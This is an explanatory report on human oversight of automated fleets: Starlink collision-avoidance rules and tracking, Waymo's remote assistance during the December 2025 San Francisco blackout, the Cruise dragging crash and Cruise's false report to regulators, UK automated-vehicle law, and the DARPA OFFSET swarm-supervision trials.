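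Two voluntary codes propose rules for which spacecraft should move to avoid a collision. In 2023 the Space Safety Coalition, an industry group, sorted objects into five classes, from those that cannot manoeuvre to those with automated avoidance and those with crews. SpaceNews reported that under these rules the more sophisticated spacecraft generally has to move, unless the operators have agreed otherwise. AIAA's *Orbital Safety Best Practices for Satellite Operators* (2026), signed by SpaceX, Amazon Leo, Eutelsat and Iridium, instead gives the duty to a satellite passing through on its way to or from its working orbit. The Coalition's 2024 code does not list SpaceX as an endorser.

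The two codes can conflict, as the rules did before the Überlingen collision. If an old satellite with weak thrusters descends through a band of Starlink orbits, the Coalition's classes assign the manoeuvre to Starlink, but the AIAA code assigns it to the old satellite.

SpaceX usually divides responsibility for such encounters by time. The satellite passing through has the first chance to move, well before the closest approach. If it does not reduce the risk enough, the Starlink satellite moves later. This arrangement still works if either side fails, and the operators do not need to talk before every manoeuvre.

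In most other encounters, the Starlink satellite moves. Outside those agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 occasions in six months when another satellite moved to avoid a Starlink satellite. This works as a right-of-way rule as long as the other satellite doesn't move. If a second large fleet adopted the same policy, both satellites might move, as in the random example. The Coalition's classes don't settle this case either. According to Kayhan Space's *Space Traffic Coordination*, which describes software built on those classes, operators whose satellites are in the same class have to coordinate directly. Amazon and China's Qianfan are now launching large fleets, so such encounters could become common.

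A rule for which satellite moves also determines which operator uses fuel. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Maneuvering Guidelines for Space Traffic Management* tested several possible rules in a simulation based on a real catalogue of objects, and found that the choice of rule affects both the system's efficiency and how the burden is divided among operators. Making the lighter satellite move, for example, spread the burden more evenly.

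### Missing and unreliable data

On 10 December 2025 the Chinese company CAS Space put nine satellites into orbit on a Kinetica 1 rocket. Two days later one of them passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 kilometres. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* reports that Michael Nicolls, SpaceX's vice president for Starlink engineering, wrote that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with the operators of existing satellites. Jonathan's Space Report, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's newsletter, suggested that the object might have been a United Arab Emirates satellite.

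The approach happened during a known gap in screening. A launch company can complete its required checks and still leave new satellites unscreened for one day to several weeks, until the Space Force has catalogued and started screening them. An operator can narrow the gap by publishing their paths soon after the satellites separate from the rocket.

SpaceX's July 2026 filing complained about more than this launch. It described operators who publish nothing for long periods, give too little warning of manoeuvres, or post physically impossible paths. It added that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predicted orbits nor contact details. In October 2026, WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reported that SpaceX had counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that fell within four hours of another satellite's unannounced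 manoeuvre. Starlink satellites had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of those satellites' operators shared flight paths.

The same filing lists 22 cases in which a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk as planned. Grouped by cause, they give a somewhat different picture:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Inconsistent radar tracking, mostly of objects that do not manoeuvre | 12 |
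| New satellites in the screening gap after launch | 5 |
| Warning delayed by a Space-Track outage | 3 |
| Manoeuvring satellite with an inaccurate ephemeris or none | 2 |

Three of the five cases in the screening gap involved satellites from the December Kinetica launch. Better sharing by operators might have prevented up to seven of the 22 failures. It would have done little to prevent the twelve tracking failures, most of which required better measurements. The list is limited because SpaceX compiled it and because it cannot include close approaches that nobody detected.

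SpaceX has responded to poor tracking by building its own service. Starlink satellites carry cameras called star trackers to work out which way they are pointing, and these cameras also pick up other objects passing by. SpaceX's *Stargaze* describes a system that combines about 30 million such sightings a day, from nearly 30,000 cameras, to predict the objects' orbits.

In a separate incident in late 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass another company's satellite at a distance of about 9,000 metres. Five hours before the closest approach, the other satellite manoeuvred without warning, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and within an hour the Starlink satellite had planned a manoeuvre to avoid the other satellite.

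SpaceX argues that the response might have failed if it had required human approval. The timing in this case only weakly supports this, because a person might well have approved one manoeuvre in the hours that remained. The number of manoeuvres is a better argument against requiring approval, since Starlink made 207,152 in six months, or one every 76 seconds, and a person who had to approve each one could hardly examine any of them.

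### One company's software as the default rule

SpaceX opened Stargaze to outside operators on 25 August 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators* (2026). The service is free, but when SpaceX announced the system, it said operators must share their own predicted orbits to receive warnings. This gives operators a reason to share, after years of appeals had failed to persuade many of them, but it also makes them depend on a competitor for safety information.

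Richard DalBello, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, welcomed Stargaze but also wanted a neutral public service not tied to "any single operator's platform, incentives, or service terms". Breaking Defense's *SpaceX unveils ‘Stargaze’ space tracking system* (2026), which quoted him, also reported that Stargaze covers only the lower part of low Earth orbit. The public service he had in mind, the Traffic Coordination System for Space, belongs to his former office. The Trump administration tried to end its funding in the 2026 budget, but by August 2026 it had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites. *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (Borowitz, 2026) explains that the system supplies data and warnings, and that operators decide whether to move their satellites.

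Oktenli worries that software can hide the decision to move a satellite. A collision probability is an estimate, but if a program moves a satellite whenever the estimate passes a fixed number, whoever set that number has also decided when the satellite may act. He wants operators to separate the evidence, the choice of action and the authority to act. He accepts that requiring a person to approve every small correction could be dangerous, so he would let software make minor manoeuvres within limits fixed in advance. Those limits would tighten when data are old or models give conflicting results.

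A simple threshold can have the opposite effect, with worse data leading to more action. In the earlier example, raising the uncertainty from 50 to 100 metres triggered a manoeuvre for an encounter that the software would otherwise have ignored. Manoeuvring may still be the safer choice, because staying put on poor data is also risky. Oktenli would allow the safest response authorised in advance. But a manoeuvre makes other operators' forecasts out of date, and if their software reacts in turn, it may create new close approaches. Oktenli does not think such a chain reaction is inevitable. He proposes that operators agree on how to record who has accepted the duty to move and for how long, but he does not want a single worldwide threshold.

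### Liability between states

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is responsible for the space activities of its private companies, and the launching state is liable for damage its satellites cause, as New Space Economy summarises. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, the launching state pays for a collision in orbit only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. A state that arranges a launch and a state that provides the launch site both count as launching states, so one satellite can have several.

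Fault is hard to establish without a binding right-of-way rule. If two satellites collided after both had moved, each side could cite a different voluntary code. A state might argue that ignoring a widely accepted code was careless, but the codes create no duty to pay compensation. Liability may even discourage operators from sharing safety information, since an operator that publishes a wrong prediction gives the other side evidence against it. The Space Safety Coalition urges companies to work with regulators to reduce the legal risk of sharing such information in good faith.

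National licences are more specific. SpaceX reports its manoeuvres and failures because the FCC wrote the company's voluntary commitments into its licences. Few other operators have to do the same, so nobody can compare Starlink's record with theirs. SpaceX wants the FCC to extend the reporting duty to every operator. Sgobba proposes that regulators require each applicant, before launch, to forecast how many avoidance manoeuvres its fleet will need each year and to show that the satellites have enough fuel and automation to make them.

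## Robotaxis that all ask for help at once: San Francisco, December 2025

Starlink satellites manoeuvre without human approval, but Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has staff available to respond when its cars request help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led so many cars to request help that the staff fell behind. Cars stood still in traffic, and some blocked fire crews and an ambulance.

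### The car drives and people answer questions

Software in each Waymo car controls steering, braking and speed. When the software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to remote assistance staff in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with oddly placed cones, where a staff member tells the car which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the staff member can propose a path. The software checks the path against current sensor data and can reject it or wait before following it, for instance until a cyclist has passed.

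Waymo explained in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) that a remote staff member answers one request, usually within seconds, then returns to a pool and takes the next request from any car. The cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone replies. A specialist team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. It also has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

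On paper, the car's decision always prevails over the staff member's, but the car can still act on bad advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Markey's office, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant had given the car incorrect information. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these staff are drivers "in a very real sense", though they lack full remote control.

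A remote assistant who takes a request can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras, view a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and rewind the feeds. The car's own software produces the picture, so any object the software missed would be absent from it, though the object might still appear on the video. Remote assistants also have no reason to look at a car that has not sent a request, even if its software has badly misinterpreted the street.

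Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the number of remote staff on duty as about 70 worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is roughly one person for every 43 cars, though the number of cars on the road per person is lower because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. Waymo treats the exact ratio as a trade secret. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to reveal how often their staff intervene, so outsiders cannot work out how busy the staff are.

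### The blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car first asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross and waits for the reply.

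The timeline below combines Waymo's account with the city's records, which appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | Signals start to fail; Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
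| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level |
| 5:28 p.m. | The city asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | The city asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew; ten minutes later the dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and steps up efforts to park cars or return them to depots |
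| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve 63 cars. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stops, not cars.

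The number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption because it includes ordinary waits in heavy traffic. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or how many involved a pending request. The city recorded 42 separate incidents involving autonomous vehicles, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but this is an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

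Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo later told city officials that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline. The overload therefore slowed the channel the city could have used to tell Waymo which cars to move first. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. Dispatchers had already had similar trouble on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

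The surge does not explain every failure. The car at the substation was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 p.m., well before the requests piled up.

### How many people a fleet needs

Waymo has not published how often its cars ask for help, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a thousand cars each send one request an hour, and a person takes 30 seconds to answer each one. That is 30,000 seconds of work an hour, which would keep about 8 people busy. If a blackout makes each car send a request every five minutes, the work grows to 360,000 seconds an hour and would take 100 people.

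A careful company would have more than 8 people on duty, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. If the cars' requests are unrelated, the number in progress at any moment follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. Its mean here is 8.3, and its standard deviation is the square root of the mean, about 2.9. With 20 people on duty, about four standard deviations above the mean, fewer than one request in 2,000 would have to wait, usually for only a few seconds.

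Now suppose 20 people are on duty when the blackout begins. Together they answer 2,400 requests an hour. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough of the fleet is stuck. If each car drives for five minutes after each answer before needing another, 2,400 answers an hour keep 2,400 × 5/60 = 200 cars moving. The other 800 stand still, and each waits about 20 minutes for a reply.

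This couldn't be predicted from the average load, which came from days when the cars had unrelated problems. In a blackout, the same cause makes every car ask for help. Hiring 20 more people would get another 200 cars moving, and so would changing the software so that each car needs help only once every ten minutes.

### Why the backlog grew

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and had not yet adapted them to the fleet's current size. Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble.

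Waymo's own timeline supports him. The company suspended service almost an hour after requests surged, and it built an automatic alert for such surges only afterwards. But the suspension did not clear the streets, since reports to the city peaked after 6 p.m. Cars returning to their depots probably also had to cross intersections where the signals were dark. Suspending service earlier, while the staff could still keep up, would have worked better.

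Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. In the invented example, that would mean keeping 80 more people ready to start work within minutes, which would be expensive for a rare event. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* reports that she and Koopman also want companies to need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, which could block roads while increasing the need for ambulances.

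In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered whether wireless links had failed, the cars had rejected all the advice they received, or Waymo had managed the queue badly. Waymo later said that replies had been slow, which makes the first two less likely as the main cause but leaves the third possible.

Smith had noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose nine cars are stuck behind a tenth. Answering the nine first won't get any of them moving, but answering the car in front may free them all. A system that treats each request as independent cannot identify that car. Smith suspected that the whole industry had this weakness.

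Under the industry's standard classification, a level 4 car can reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car relies on a person to take over. Smith also argued that a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3. Waymo told Markey that its cars remain in charge of driving while they wait for advice, yet its filing with the CPUC describes cars waiting at traffic lights that had lost power until staff had dealt with their requests. The two statements are consistent only if standing still in an intersection counts as safe driving. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck that received no answer would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

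The Lloyd's Register Foundation's "graceful pause" has the same limit. Although one paused car is an inconvenience, hundreds pausing together can block the streets for everyone else.

### Changes in 2026

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces requests for help. Its new alert, triggered by a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, is a runtime monitor for the whole fleet and can detect a pattern that no single car's data would show. Waymo has also introduced a system for ranking urgent problems and given its hotline staff more training.

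Cutting the number of requests is cheaper than keeping a large reserve of staff, but it means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo has not revealed how often staff stopped a car from crossing unsafely after it asked for confirmation, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the checks provided.

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's lawyer cited trade secrets when officials at a CPUC conference on 9 January asked how many cars had stalled. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later but did not give up its claim to keep such data confidential. At a city hearing on 2 March, it apologised for the disruption but still declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would increase its capacity.

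In April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials electronically order robotaxis out of an area, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set training standards for remote staff and require more reporting of immobilised vehicles. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, or where and in what weather it operates, as CDLLife reported. From 1 July, police could issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car appeared to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer had 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty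 Deployment* (2026).

The 30-second rule deals directly with the long waits on the hotline. The power to clear an area would have helped less on 20 December, because an order to leave does little to move a car that is already stuck. The city had already sent two messages telling companies to avoid the area of the 5:32 p.m. fire, and a Waymo car still blocked one of the crews.

San Francisco wanted regulators to go further and require emergency plans scaled to each fleet's size, joint exercises with city agencies, and data on where and how long cars stop each time. The CPUC did not take up these requests in the proposed decision it published in September. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers issues such as permits, exemptions and airports, but its list of issues does not include outages or stalled cars.

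A bill by the California state senator Dave Cortese would require one staff member for every three vehicles, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). In the invented example, this would mean 333 people, more than three times as many as the blackout required. On an ordinary day, about 8 of them would have work to do. The bill would also require a trained worker to reach a vehicle within 10 minutes of a call, which would help with cars that remote staff cannot move. In Austin, Texas, for example, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer got in and drove the car away, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported. At the federal level, Senator Markey has asked the road safety regulator to investigate remote assistance and is drafting legislation, according to the Office of Senator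 Markey.

### Other fleets that stopped together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police started receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said 100 or more cars were affected, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes passengers stranded for hours and videos of cars that other drivers had hit from behind, though police reported no injuries.

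Police attributed the Wuhan incident to a fault in Baidu's system, whereas the trigger in San Francisco was the city's power supply. More remote staff might not have helped in Wuhan if the cars could not act on their advice. After the incident, China suspended new licences for autonomous vehicles nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*.

In May, Waymo suspended service in six US cities after cars drove onto flooded roads (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026). Over the Fourth of July holiday, some of its cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). In November, several cars caused traffic jams in the city when they could not get through flooded streets, and Waymo paused service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses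 service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

A map of blacked-out areas helps with none of these. An alert triggered by any sudden rise in stopped cars would cover more causes than one tied to traffic signals. Waymo can also pause service before trouble starts, as it did when a flash flood warning was issued for San Francisco within a week of the blackout.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

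During the blackout, the waiting cars at least signalled that they needed help. An operator has a harder task when a car misjudges its situation and acts on the mistake, as a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did on 2 October 2023.

A human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

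Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened, and the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's data. According to their findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, the car moved the second time because its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and its programmed response was to pull out of traffic. If the software had classified the crash correctly, the car would have stayed where it was. One of its side cameras had a view of the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but never classified or tracked them as part of a person.

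Remote staff had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging because it was over within seconds. The first video clip Cruise received showed the impact but ended before the car moved again. Employees discovered the dragging early the next morning, from longer recordings. Even full live video would have shown them only what the car did. Engineers had to reconstruct how the software had classified the impact to find out why the car did it.

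More than a hundred Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives played the video for the DMV but did not mention the dragging. The reviewers found that a poor internet connection had probably stopped officials from seeing the video clearly. The DMV said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

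Cruise also left the dragging out of its written report to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. It took an engineering investigation to explain the car's mistake, but regulators did not know about the dragging simply because Cruise had the facts and did not pass them on.

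### The UK's named companies

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes into service. Each authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that answers for how the vehicle drives. A person in the driving seat who could take over, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. A robotaxi may have no user-in-charge. For such journeys the Act provides for a second company, a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey.

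The Act counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately in the driving. Waymo's cars would probably meet this definition, because Waymo says its remote assistance staff respond to requests and do not watch the road. The operator would still have to notice when its cars were in trouble, including cars that had not asked for help.

If the Act applied to the San Francisco blackout, the self-driving entity would be responsible for software that stopped at dark signals to request confirmation, and the operator would be responsible for the shortage of staff and the unanswered hotline. One company can hold both roles, as Waymo does in effect. If a taxi firm ran cars on another company's software, the two could still dispute whether the software had sent too many requests or the firm had hired too few people.

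The Act also addresses the kind of secrecy that followed the Cruise crash. A company commits an offence if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information they require, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Independent inspectors can investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame, much as the BFU did after Überlingen. The Act leaves operators' detailed duties to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

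## One supervisor and a hundred robots: the OFFSET field trials

Robotics researchers have a standard formula for how many machines one person can run, a question Waymo faces in staffing its fleet. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called this number the fan-out and calculated it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

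fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a person can leave each robot for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds to help it, the fan-out is 10 / 0.5 + 1 = 21. While the person helps one robot, the other 20 keep working, and the person returns to each one just as its 10 minutes run out.

### Why the formula gives too high a number

The person in this example never gets a break, because 21 robots at 30 seconds each fill the whole cycle of ten and a half minutes. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance suffered once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. That limit alone would cut the number of robots to 14.

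Robots also have to wait when the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If each robot waits 30 seconds on average, the fan-out falls from 21 to 600 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 11. Using data from a simulator in which one person supervised four drones, they found that waiting lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from people failing to notice a problem. Even when the software handled nearly everything and people dealt only with exceptions, the predicted fan-out fell by 36%.

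Switching between robots also takes time, because the person has to recall what each one was doing. If this adds 15 seconds to every interaction, the fan-out in the example is 14, even with no waiting. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledged that the effort per robot rises with the number of robots, and that robots in a crowded space get in each other's way.

Fan-out also depends on how much the operator trusts the robots. A person who believes that a robot can manage alone for only 5 minutes, when it can manage for 10, will check it twice as often as necessary, which cuts the fan-out from 21 to 11. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) presents a model that separates how long a robot can manage from how long its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models both predicted more robots than people could handle.

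The formula also depends on robots needing help at different times. If a radio fault stops all 21 at once, the last one waits 10 minutes for help, much as Waymo's cars queued for answers during the blackout.

### Giving orders to groups

In the simulator studies that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person could control between 1 and 12 aircraft, or 1 and 8 ground vehicles. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted small infantry units to command far more. Its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) started in 2017 and held six field experiments, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The last took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Tennessee-Kentucky border. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a complete swarm.

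Both teams had the operator command groups of robots. If an order takes 30 seconds to give and sends out ten robots, the operator spends only 3 seconds per robot, and the formula gives a fan-out of 201. That figure should not be taken literally, because robots working as a group are not independent, but the time saved per robot explains why group orders were essential.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how this worked in the Raytheon team's swarm. The team wrote a mission plan in phases beforehand, and the supervisor started each phase when conditions seemed right. The supervisor could also choose a tactic, such as "surveil", from a menu and point to a building. A central program called the dispatcher then picked nearby robots with suitable equipment, for example drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls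 and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Each robot planned its own route. A drone with a low battery could hand its task to another.

The robots were small commercial models costing about $750 to $3,900 and carried no real weapons. Printed codes around the town stood for civilians, enemies, explosives and clues. A robot read a code with its camera and could "neutralise" an enemy over a short-range radio link, while some codes could disable the robot in the same way.

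On 16 November one supervisor had 91 real robots. After the team added 30 simulated ones, the supervisor used 103 different robots, though not all at once. The Northrop Grumman team reached a higher number with real robots. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) reports that one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles.

The supervisor also did not work alone. On the Raytheon team, other people ran the dispatcher, changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. Another team member told the supervisor which plans and tactics to launch, so the supervisor did not make all the decisions.

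### What the display showed and left out

The supervisor stood in a room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset displayed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the supervisor could turn and enlarge. Pointing at a robot showed its type, equipment, battery level, current task and planned route, and whether its data were up to date. Side panels listed the tactics in progress and the known hazards.

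The supervisor had no live video. The team had tried it in earlier experiments and found that the pictures were poor, the network had little spare capacity, and robots inside buildings lost contact altogether. The software also hid discoveries it ranked as less relevant, unless the supervisor asked to see everything. When a robot recognised a code, an icon appeared on the map with no indication of how certain the recognition was.

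The radio network caused the worst gaps. Robots needed a clear line of sight to a base station, and when messages backed up, the positions on the display could be 30 seconds old or more. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. One supervisor recalled that the team kept giving orders even though they knew that neither the display nor the dispatcher had accurate information.

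On 17 November, in strong gusts, the supervisor launched a mission and the display failed to update. Some of the older drones began to fall out of the sky, probably because of the wind. The supervisor could not order the others back until the data feed was working again.

The Northrop Grumman team had its robots relay messages for one another instead of using a central base station. Taranta and colleagues point out that with a central station, two neighbouring robots could exchange positions only if both were connected to it, which increased the risk of a collision.

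The dispatcher also treated real and simulated robots alike when choosing which to use, so an order meant for simulated drones could launch real ones close to the safety crew. In one early shift the supervisor had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that a mistake might hurt someone. Both supervisors found it hard work to choose individual robots, and one said it left no attention for anything else.

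### How hard the supervisors worked

Adams and colleagues measured workload during twelve shifts. Each supervisor wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Every five seconds, software combined these signals into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. The supervisors also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

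Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, equivalent to about 31 minutes in nearly 17 hours. None was low enough to count as underload. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise a hundred robots of different types.

The average hides large differences between shifts, and the number of robots does not explain them:

| Shift (November 2021) | Supervisor | Robots available | Scores in overload |
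|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | First | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14th, 8 a.m. | First | About 90 real, plus simulated | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10 a.m. | Second | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17th, noon | Second | Up to 81 real or 125 simulated, with repeated network failures | 6.1% |
| 18th, 1:30 p.m. | Both; only the first measured | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

Faults and interventions seem to have contributed more to overload than the size of the swarm. The first supervisor was overloaded far more often with 26 simulated robots than with about 90 real ones. The longest continuous overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds. It occurred on the 17th, when the second supervisor was trying to get orders through a failing system and only two real drones had flown that shift. On the 16th, important visitors watched for the first 35 minutes, and 16% of scores in that period were in overload.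 The supervisor would normally have let blocked robots clear the blockage themselves, but stepped in early to keep the swarm moving.

The 3.1% figure is uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a person supervising one aircraft. This is a serious gap for a job done almost entirely by eye, and it could have hidden moments of overload. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers replaced the missing readings with random values drawn from the good ones. On the other hand, stress raises heart rate and breathing, which made the supervisors appear to be doing more physical work than they were. The supervisors' own workload ratings averaged 33, while the software's scores averaged 47.

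Only two people took part. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. The results show that an expert can do the job, but they are little evidence of how a soldier with a few weeks of training would do. Low workload also does not show that a swarm is safe, since a relaxed supervisor can still be in charge of a dangerous one.

### When an order comes too soon

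Fan-out treats neglect as something that only makes robots worse. Laboratory experiments suggest that a swarm can also benefit from being left alone.

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a field and find 40 targets. Each person gave the whole swarm a heading. The robots had imperfect compasses, so they set off in slightly different directions, then used consensus to settle on a shared heading. Each new order brought the errors back, and the robots had to reach consensus again. If orders came too quickly, the swarm split up, which hampered the search because a target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it together.

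Everyone did the task three times, once with no delay, once with a 10-second delay in each direction, and once with the same delay plus a display of the robots' predicted positions.

| Condition | Orders given | Connectedness of the swarm | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

Connectedness is a standard mathematical measure of how well a network holds together. With a delay, people waited to see what their last order had done, gave fewer orders, and kept the swarm more connected, but they found fewer targets. The predictive display recovered most of the loss. Walker and colleagues found that people did well either by letting the robots agree on a heading or by pulling them together early, but could not get an accurate heading and a tight group at the same time.

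Waiting before correcting an order can even get a swarm to its goal sooner. Suppose that every second each robot turns through half the angle between its current heading and the ordered one. The swarm is facing 0 degrees and has just received an order to turn to 80 when the operator decides that 40 would be better. If the operator corrects the order at once, the swarm's heading is 20 degrees after one second, 30 after two and 35 after three, still 5 degrees short. If the operator waits one second, the swarm reaches 40 degrees under the old order, and the new order keeps it there.

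Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of systems with linear equations of motion, and gave an algorithm for calculating the best time to give an order. In a later experiment, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing, and that displays showing how far the swarm had settled could help them.

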